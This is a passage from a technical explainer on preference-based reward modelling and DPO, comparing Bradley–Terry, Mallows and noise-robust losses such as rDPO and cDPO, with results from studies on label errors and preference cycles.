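Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model writes response y, r(y) is the reward, and π*(y) is its probability after ideal training. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

In the five-annotator example, B's score is 0.31 higher than A's, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 58% for B. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model will write B 21 times as often as A. This gives B a 95% share of the output, even though three of the five annotators prefer A. With β = 1, B's share would be 58%. The labels don't determine which value of β is right.

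Scores also can't be reliably compared across prompts if all the comparisons are between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes none of the model's predictions, because the constant cancels in the formula above. A score of 7 on a cooking question and a score of 5 on a history question therefore don't show that the cooking answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". This matters when a developer discards every response below a fixed score.

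Even for a single prompt, a gap measures how reliably annotators choose one response over the other, not how much better it is. If nearly everyone prefers the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, the gap will be large even though the improvement is trivial. A serious factual error that half the annotators miss could produce a smaller gap. Large gaps are also the least certain, because they depend on a few unusual choices by annotators. The order of two responses is therefore usually more trustworthy than the gap between them, although the five-annotator example shows that even the order depends on the method.

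### Whether reward models need the Bradley–Terry formula

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley–Terry model is "not a necessary choice" if only the order of responses matters. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Any order-consistent model is good enough for this, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which response that is. Their argument doesn't extend to training with the penalty described above, where the exponential formula makes the size of each gap between scores matter.

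Their alternative trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without the opponent as input, and uses the log-odds of winning as the score. In the five-annotator example, B won 70% of its comparisons, A 60% and C 20%, which gives scores of 0.85, 0.41 and −1.39. The classifier also puts B first, so it does not resolve that disagreement.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two of Anthropic's feedback datasets. They replaced the human annotators with an existing reward model and introduced errors into 5% to 38% of its labels, making errors rarer when the model's scores for the two responses were further apart. They then trained small reward models on 40,000 of these labels and used them to pick the best of 500 responses. Classifiers lost less accuracy as errors became more common, but the Bradley–Terry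 models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In a separate test with between 5,000 and 40,000 labels at a fixed noise setting, the classifiers consistently did better.

The classifiers' advantage likely comes from how easily each method learns from noisy labels. It can't come from the Bradley–Terry formula describing the errors badly, because the simulated annotators made errors according to that formula. The simulation didn't include a constant error rate, annotators who want different things, or stable cycles, so the experiment can't show how either method performs under those conditions.

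Comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models further, especially when the two responses to a single prompt were of similar quality. Such comparisons could also put responses to different prompts on a common scale. However, a person might find it hard to say whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax law, a difficulty the simulated annotator did not have.

More recent work has mostly generalised the Bradley–Terry formula rather than abandoned it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a broader probabilistic model that reduces to Bradley–Terry only under particular assumptions. Yao and colleagues' results also cover the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. Adding a cyclic term improved Huang and colleagues' benchmark scores only slightly. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues still listed as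 an open question whether more flexible models would represent human preferences better or improve training. The evidence so far suggests that Bradley–Terry is a convenient default that developers can replace, but that no replacement is clearly the best.

### Why most training data contain almost no cycles

Anthropic's early HH dataset, for example, can't reveal cycles. It has about 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses, according to Fang and colleagues, so each response typically appears in only one comparison. Every response in a cycle must appear in at least two. Unless the same text appears in several pairs, the dataset can't contain a detectable cycle, however careless or inconsistent its annotators were.

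Ford's condition fails in such data because no two pairs share a response and each pair has one winner. Giving each response its own score would therefore be pointless, and the model can learn only because its shared weights treat similar responses alike. If annotators chose the more cautious response in 70% of similar pairs, the model learns roughly a 70% preference for caution. The other 30% could be mistakes, the choices of people who dislike caution, or cases where some other quality mattered more.

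These explanations can't be told apart from the formula alone. In Sun and colleagues' account, an annotator adds her own bias to the true value of each response and always picks the one with the higher total, so her answers aren't random. If the biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the share of annotators who prefer one response to another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. Each annotator then has a consistent ranking and never produces a cycle.

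The same probabilities arise if all annotators share the same scores and each answer is an independent random draw. One annotator comparing three equally good responses would then produce a cycle 25% of the time. The two accounts predict different data only when the same person compares several overlapping pairs.

The same 160,000 comparisons could provide testable data if they covered all three pairs among three responses for about 53,000 prompts, with one annotator handling each prompt. At a constant error rate of 10%, about 4,800 of these sets would be cycles, enough for a precise estimate of the error rate. However, the dataset would contain 160,000 responses instead of 320,000, so the reward model would be trained on less varied data.

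Datasets that compare chatbots rather than individual responses are much denser. One version of the Chatbot Arena data contains 136,000 votes on 53 chatbots, an average of about 99 votes per possible pair. That is enough to look for cycles in the majority's preferences. But such a cycle would not show that any one user contradicted herself, because the votes come from many users and concern many prompts.

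### Where a ranking model fits

A ranking model is most useful when the list of items is short and fixed and each item appears in several comparisons, as when annotators compare several responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues describe two training methods that use such a list. RRHF takes the order from a reward model and penalises the language model whenever it gives a lower-ranked response a higher average log-probability per token than a higher-ranked one. PRO takes the order from people and trains the language model to favour the best response over all the others, then the second best over the rest, and so on.

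Both methods assume the order is known. If the annotators' comparisons contradict each other, a Mallows model with an error rate could first estimate the order and show which parts of it are uncertain. The language model would then learn from the estimated order and generalise to new prompts. The Mallows model would not have to score unseen text, because it would only prepare the labels.

Rankings have a similar use in robotics. Sørensen and colleagues cite sequential preference ranking, a 2023 method by Hwang and colleagues for learning from human feedback. A person compares each new trajectory, a recorded stretch of behaviour, with an earlier one. The system ranks the trajectories by preference and infers further comparisons from the order, so one answer can provide several training labels.

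The saving depends on the answers being right. Suppose a person reports preferring A to B and B to C. If the error rate is 10% and all six rankings of A, B and C were equally likely beforehand, the inferred preference for A over C has an 84% chance of being correct, compared with 90% for a direct answer about A and C alone. Inferred labels should therefore carry less weight than reported ones, and the error rate can be used to calculate how much less.

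A ranking model also suits the evaluation of a fixed set of trained models. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained versions of a Llama language model on feedback from different groups of people to test whether a demographically representative panel, chosen by a lottery with quotas, would lead to better behaviour than the full pool of annotators. GPT-5.2 ranked five models' answers to 3,000 questions, five times for each question, based on principles that a representative group of Americans had helped write.

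With five models there are only 120 possible rankings, so Sana and colleagues could try every one as the central ranking of a Mallows model. The best-fitting ranking put the model trained on the representative panel first and the untrained model last. Bradley–Terry scores and the Kemeny method gave the same order, as did a thousand refits of the Mallows model to resampled data.

The Mallows fit gives less information about the distances between the models. The study reports a dispersion of 0.219, but this number matches its win rates only if it is the precision α, in which case two neighbouring models would keep their order in 55% of rankings. If it were the dispersion φ, it would imply 82%, far above the observed rates. The Mallows model also gives every neighbouring pair the same probability of keeping its order. In the data, the panel's model beat its nearest rival 57.6% of the time, while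 the models in third and fourth place were almost level at 52.0%. The Bradley–Terry scores reflect this difference, with gaps of 0.28 and 0.09.

The judge supplied complete rankings, so its answers couldn't contain cycles, and the study needed no error layer. But the five repeated rankings of each question let us separate the judge's inconsistency from differences between questions. On average, two rankings of the same question agreed on about 89% of pairs. If the disagreements were independent mistakes, the judge's error rate was about 6%. Most of the variation in the 15,000 rankings therefore came from differences between questions. A two-layer model could give each question its own hidden ranking, as Crispino and colleagues did for each listener, and use the error rate for the judge's inconsistency.

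## Putting an error rate into reward and policy training

A developer can keep the reward model and allow for mistakes in the preference labels by including the error rate ε in the training loss. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, and later work has mostly applied the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model.

DPO starts from the formula for ideal training, in which a response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels when we subtract one reward from another, so the reward gap between the chosen response w and the rejected response l is

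Δ = β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

DPO puts this gap into the usual loss, −log σ(Δ), and adjusts the language model to reduce that loss. Training starts from the reference model, so all gaps are zero at first. With β = 0.1, reaching a gap of 2.2 means raising the odds of w against l about 3.5 billion times. If each response has 200 tokens, this takes an average change of only about 6% in each token's probability. The losses below depend only on Δ, so they work for both reward models and DPO.

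### Three losses with an error rate

Suppose an annotator's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but she misreports each one with probability ε. As in the two-layer model, the probability of a report combines correct answers and mistakes:

P(w over l) = (1−ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ) = ε + (1−2ε)σ(Δ)

The mixture loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Christiano and colleagues used it with a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so ε is 0.05 and the predicted probability never exceeds 95%. They reasoned that people have a constant probability of error, which doesn't fall to zero as the difference in reward between two video clips grows. Their interface also let people call two clips equally good, which counted as half a label in each direction. If people called the clips impossible to compare, the pair was dropped. These options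 kept some indifferent answers from being treated as mistakes.

Label smoothing is a simpler alternative, known as conservative DPO or cDPO when the gap comes from DPO:

loss = −(1−ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the mixture loss. For a single label, the smoothed loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, so Δ = log((1−ε)/ε), or 2.2 at an error rate of 10%. This equals the penalty for one violation in the hidden-ranking model. Smoothing therefore keeps the gap finite even when no label contradicts another, whereas the plain and mixture losses would keep widening it.

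Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' own loss, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the reversed label instead of adding it:

loss = [−(1−ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ)] / (1−2ε)

At ε = 0.1, this is 1.125 times the loss for the reported label minus 0.125 times the loss for its reverse. If nine labels in ten are right, the terms for the reversed preference cancel on average, leaving exactly the plain loss on the correct labels. The correction also increases variance. By Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, rDPO needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many labels as DPO does with clean data, or 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

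Training with these losses also gives different results when data is plentiful. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time and reverse 10% of their answers by mistake, 74% of the labels will favour A.

| Loss, with ε = 0.1 where it applies | Learned preference for A |
|---|---|
| Plain | 74% |
| Mixture | 80% |
| Smoothing | 69% |
| Corrected (rDPO) | 80% |

Label smoothing prevents overconfidence but doesn't correct for annotators' mistakes. Those mistakes have already pulled the observed preference rates towards 50%, and smoothing pulls the estimate further in the same direction.

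The mixture and the corrected loss undo flipped labels, provided that the flips really are errors. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 90% of people prefer long answers and 10% prefer short ones. With ε set to 0.1, the minority's labels all count as mistakes under both losses, and the best gap is infinite. The plain loss would settle at a gap of 2.2, which still predicts that 10% of people prefer short answers.

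### The constant error rate as a special case

The hidden-ranking model is the mixture with σ(Δ) replaced by a step function, which is 1 when the chosen response has the higher score and 0 when it has the lower one. A label has probability 1 − ε if the scores agree with it and ε if they don't, whatever the size of the gap. Over all labels, the loss is the number of labels the scores disagree with times log((1−ε)/ε), plus a constant, so the scores that minimize it order the responses by a Kemeny ranking.

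Multiplying all scores by a large number makes σ behave like such a step, so the mixture can come as close to a constant error rate as fitting the data requires. It can also keep a gradual slope for close pairs. This makes it similar to the model that the gambling experiments supported, which combines a small constant error rate with variation that depends on the pair.

### How hard a disputed label pulls

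The slope of the loss with respect to Δ measures how strongly a label pulls the two scores towards the labelled order. The next table gives this pull at ε = 0.1 when the model's scores strongly contradict the label (Δ = −4), when they are equal, and when they strongly agree with it.

| Loss | Δ = −4 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Mixture | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
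| Smoothing | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Corrected (rDPO) | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

Only the mixture discounts labels that look wrong. At Δ = −4, a true preference would be very unlikely to produce this label, so by Bayes' rule there is an 86% chance that the label is a mistake, and its pull shrinks to an eighth of what it is under plain DPO. Smoothing subtracts ε from every label's pull, and rDPO adds ε/(1−2ε). A reversed label therefore pulls harder in the wrong direction under rDPO than under plain DPO, and rDPO relies on correct labels, which are more numerous, to outweigh it.

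Because of the constant addition, a label's pull under rDPO never falls below 0.125, so the loss on a label that nothing contradicts decreases without limit as the gap widens. The correction is right on average over many similar labels, but it doesn't stop a large model from memorising individual ones.

The mixture's discount slows learning when the model is wrong and the label is right. A label's pull is strongest, at 0.5, when the model gives the reported preference a probability of 25%. Below 25%, the pull weakens as that probability falls. If an early batch of labels has trained a model to score confident answers highly, a later label that correctly rejects a confident falsehood may have little effect. At Δ = −4, it would take about eight such labels to pull as hard as one does under the plain loss.

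### Dispersion that depends on the prompt

People agree on the answer to some prompts much more than on others. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, brought the Mallows model into DPO for this reason. They assume a central ranking of the possible responses to each prompt x, with its own dispersion φ(x), and use a response's position in that ranking as its negative reward. With the Spearman distance, the loss becomes

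−log σ(−2 log φ(x) × Δ)

Plain DPO is the special case in which φ(x) is 0.61 for every prompt, since −2 log φ(x) is then 1. A second version uses the Kendall distance and replaces σ with Mallows's formula for two items a given number of places apart.

Chen and colleagues cannot observe φ(x) directly, so they estimate it from the language model's own uncertainty. They measure the entropy of the model's next-token predictions along the chosen and rejected responses, divide it by the largest possible value, and take the negative logarithm, so low entropy gives a large factor. They then scale the factors to average 1 over the dataset. The factor is above average for "What is the capital of Kentucky?" and below average for "How do you get over a fear?" For completions of film reviews, almost all factors lay between 0.8 and 1.2. At a gap of 1, those two values give predicted preferences of 69%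 and 77%, compared with 73% for plain DPO.

The gains over DPO were modest. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's HH data and had GPT-4 compare the results. The Spearman version won 57.7% of comparisons with DPO at β = 0.1 but only 50.7% at β = 0.5. On two other datasets, the two versions won between 53% and 61%. With the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 42.6% to 43.1%. The paper leaves open why the method works and how much the dispersion factor contributes.

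The two-layer model has separate parameters for dispersion, which is how much preferences differ among people, and for an individual's error rate. MallowsPO has only a dispersion parameter. It gives less weight to prompts on which people disagree, such as one about the best American city to live in, but does not account for someone who knows the capital of Kentucky and clicks on the wrong response.

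Entropy is also an indirect measure of disagreement. A model asked for a birthday poem can begin in many ways, so its entropy is high, but most readers might still agree on which of two poems is better. Chen and colleagues checked the estimate only against simulated rankings, where it followed the true dispersion closely.

### A Mallows loss with a constant error rate

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) uses a Mallows model with a less familiar distance, the reverse major index. For every two adjacent items in a person's ranking that the group ranking puts in the opposite order, the distance increases by the number of items below the upper one in that person's ranking. For three items with the group ranking A, B, C and φ = 1/9, the model gives these probabilities.

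| Ranking | Kendall distance | Reverse major index | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 80.1% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1 | 8.9% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1 | 8.9% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 1.0% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2 | 1.0% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 3 | 0.1% |

Each pairwise reversal (C above A, B above A, or C above B) occurs in three rankings, whose total probability is 10%. Under the Kendall distance with the same φ, a reversal of A and C had a probability of only 2.1%. Tang and Feng's appendix gives the general result that the less preferred of two responses wins with probability φ/(1+φ), however far apart the two are in the group ranking.

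This is the constant error rate again, with ε = φ/(1+φ), but in Tang and Feng's model everyone has a consistent ranking and reports it correctly. The 10% comes from people who rank the items differently. One answer per person is not enough to distinguish this from a shared ranking reported with mistakes.

The loss for one comparison is −log φ(x) if the scores contradict the label and zero if they agree with it, apart from a constant. At φ = 1/9 a violation costs 2.2, as in the hidden-ranking model. Gradient methods can't minimise this loss, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Tang and Feng therefore replace the step with a sigmoid:

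loss = −log φ(x) × σ(−Δ)

A label at Δ = −8 adds 8.0 to the plain loss but only 2.2 to this one, so a few bad labels can't dominate training. The pull is 0.55 when the scores are equal and falls to 0.04 at Δ = −4, where it is less than under the mixture. A correct label therefore has almost no influence if the model scores the rejected response much higher.

Smoothing the step into a sigmoid changes the model slightly, because the loss is no longer an exact likelihood. With a step, dividing by a constant makes the probabilities of the two possible labels add up to 1. With a sigmoid, the divisor would have to vary with Δ, and the loss leaves this out. The smoothed loss also has no finite best gap when labels conflict. If 60% of them favour A, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, while training on the smoothed loss keeps widening the gap, though ever more slowly. As with the ranking model,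 the result is an order, with little information about the strength of a preference.

Tang and Feng estimate −log φ(x) from the model's entropy, as in MallowsPO. If φ were the same for every prompt, it would only rescale the loss and wouldn't affect which scores are best. Estimating it for each prompt gives more weight to prompts on which the model is confident.

The method also handles feedback that is more detailed than a pairwise choice, such as the best two of five responses in order. Tang and Feng generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and ranked them with an existing reward model. For pairwise training, they kept the best and worst response to each prompt. The next table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

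| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| SimPO | 38.8% | 44.2% | 33.5% |
| Mallows loss, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows loss, best two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

The comparison included nine existing methods, among them SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. The Mallows loss on pairs beat DPO by more than eight points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by two after the adjustment for length, so longer responses probably account for much of the gain. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the version trained on the best two scored 25.8%, compared with 25.9% for DPO. The Mallows loss also led DPO before the length adjustment on two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, but kept its lead after the adjustment only on Mistral-7B.

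Tang and Feng suggest that relying on order alone makes the method robust to noisy labels, but this experiment didn't test that. All the labels came from one reward model, which ranks responses by score and so never produces a cycle, and the researchers added no errors.

### What random label errors do

Other researchers have added errors deliberately, usually by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), one DPO-trained model beat the model it was trained from in 85.4% of comparisons on the HH data when no labels were swapped, 80.4% when 20% were swapped and 69.8% when 40% were swapped. The corresponding figures on a summarisation dataset were 72.2%, 64.6% and 56.1%, so training still helped on both datasets with 40% of labels swapped.

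Reward models can similarly tolerate noisy labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 with varying shares of the labels randomised. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised, close to the result without noise, and 53.2%, near chance, with all of them randomised. Randomising a label is milder than reversing it, since a random label is sometimes right. For simple two-way labels, randomising a quarter would reverse only an eighth. By contrast, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found in simulations that noisier labels increased regret, the loss from acting on an imperfect reward model, under both the Bradley–Terry and the Thurstone model.

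The tolerance makes sense because random errors at a constant rate shrink the gaps between responses without changing their order. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated preferences that depend on a weighted sum of features, reversed 10% to 40% of the labels, and tuned every method on clean data. The error in plain DPO's estimated weights averaged 63% of the true weights' total size. rDPO reduced this to 41%, and a version of the mixture loss from 1988 reduced it to 39%. But the direction of the weights, which determines the order of responses, was no more accurate with rDPO than with plain DPO, and only slightly more accurate with the mixture. The corrections mainly restored the size of the gaps, which affects how far the model moves in policy training.

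Assuming label errors when there are none can make results worse. When Luo and colleagues left all labels clean, plain DPO's error was 16%, compared with 31% for the mixture and 45% for rDPO.

### Do corrections help language models?

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reported a clear success for rDPO. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels reversed, and scored the reviews from 0 to 1 with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps, rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while plain DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. When they trained separate reward models and then used reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss. Smoothing therefore helped the reward model but hurt DPO. The task was unusually easy because a classifier defined the right answer and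 the researchers had removed all close pairs.

In a harder test, Luo and colleagues reversed some of 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons at random, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the full set, giving cDPO and rDPO the true reversal rate. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each method's output to that of plain DPO trained on clean labels.

| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
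|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO recovered part of the loss. cDPO did worse than no correction at all, as we might expect from a method that shrinks the gaps a second time.

The last two methods weight each label individually. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, gives every label a weight between 1 (trusted) and 0 (reversed). It starts with ordinary DPO training, then lowers the weights of labels that strongly conflict with the trained model's predictions and trains again. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each pair's weight between the reported label, the reversed label and a tie, according to how the pair's gap compares with the average gap in recent batches.

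Both methods kept their win rates steady as errors increased, but apparently not by finding the errors. Luo and colleagues found that, with 20% of the labels reversed, 20% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on reversed labels, the share expected by chance. RW-DPO's share was 43%, but it flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels had been reversed, so part of their advantage is probably unrelated to the added errors.

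Cho and colleagues' results point to a more selective method. With 20% of the labels reversed, a reversed pair had a higher "reversed" weight than an unaltered pair about 73% of the time. Removing the reversal step also cut the average win rate on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%, with no errors added to the training data. The step may correct errors already in the original labels, or reversing some of the weight may simply restrain training.

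Luo and colleagues show a limit on how well any such method can identify reversed labels. If a label is equally likely to be right or reversed, the best possible guess about which it is will be wrong with probability 1/(1+exp(|Δ|)), even when the true reward gap Δ is known. That is 27% at a gap of 1 and 1.8% at a gap of 4. Finding every reversed label among n comparisons requires gaps of about log n, which is 9.9 for their dataset. Close pairs, on which people are probably most likely to make mistakes, are the hardest to correct from a single label.

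A model that judges its own training labels can confirm its own mistakes. To reduce this risk, Cho and colleagues begin with a period of plain DPO, before the model's predictions influence the labels. Without this warm-up and a related safeguard for uncertain cases, the average win rate fell to 48.9%, below that of plain DPO. The safeguards can't help much if the starting model and the trained model share an error.

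Across 57 combinations of datasets, models and benchmarks without added errors, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO. RE-PO weights each label and its reverse by the estimated probability that the label is right, much as the mixture does. It won an average of 49.2%, so discounting disputed labels brought no overall benefit on these data.

### Errors with a pattern

Human errors are rarely as random as the swaps in these experiments. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on HH data in which the chance of a swap depended on response length. With 20% or more of the labels wrong, Dr.DPO, which is designed to withstand the worst plausible noise, ranked held-out pairs less accurately than plain DPO. It had done well against random swaps in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, where it won 81.6% of comparisons on HH with 40% of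 the labels reversed.

Luo and colleagues found the same weakness in rDPO. When their simulated errors depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, rDPO's estimated weights were as far off in direction as plain DPO's. A single error rate can restore gaps that random mistakes have shrunk, but it can't correct for annotators being systematically fooled by length. The model learns the bias along with the preference, so it doesn't treat the biased labels as likely errors.

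### Removing cycles before training

A developer can remove contradictions from the data instead of changing the loss. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) does this for feedback from AI judges. Its method compares several responses to each question, draws an arrow for each comparison, and removes the arrows that appear in the most cycles before turning the rest into rewards. Finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal eliminates every cycle is the same NP-hard problem as finding a Kemeny ranking, so the method approximates it.

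The reasoning is that a wrong arrow tends to contradict many correct ones. Suppose the true order of four responses is A, B, C, D, and a judge compares all six pairs but wrongly reports D over A. That arrow forms one cycle with A over B and B over D, and another with A over C and C over D. No other arrow belongs to more than one three-item cycle, so the method picks out the mistake. If the judge's only mistake is C over A, the only cycle is among A, B and C, and counting can't identify which arrow is wrong. If the only mistake is C over B, there is no cycle, and the mistake stays in the data.

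*ELSPR* cleans the training data for AI judges in a similar way. It finds groups of responses linked by cycles, rearranges the preferences within each group until no cycle remains, and leaves the preferences between groups alone. Where preferences then run in both directions between two responses, it records a tie. It keeps only the judgments that agree with the cleaned preferences, about 80% of the original data.

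Whether the other fifth should have been removed depends on where the cycles came from. Huang and colleagues built cycles out of correct labels, using UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They chose three responses so that A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. In a second dataset, they added a fourth response that beat the other three on every selected quality. Their preference model reached about 75% accuracy by learning that the fourth response was best, then approached 100% as it also learned the cycle. To remove such cycles, a cleaning step would have to delete or reverse at least one correct label in each.
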